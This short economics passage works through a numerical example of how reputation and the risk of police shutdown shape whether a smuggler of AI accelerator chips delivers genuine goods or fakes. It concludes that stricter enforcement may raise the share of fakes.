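Concern for his reputation can give a smuggler reason to deliver genuine chips if he expects enough future business. Suppose he sells 60 accelerators at a time and makes $5,000 on each genuine one, or $300,000 a deal. Sending worthless fakes instead would save him $23,000 a unit, or $1.38 million, but the customer would never return. If there is a one in ten chance after each deal that the police end the business, he can expect nine more deals, worth $2.7 million, which is more than he would gain by cheating. If the chance is one in four, he can expect only three more, worth $900,000, so cheating is more profitable. Stricter enforcement may therefore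 make smuggled chips more likely to be fake as well as scarcer.
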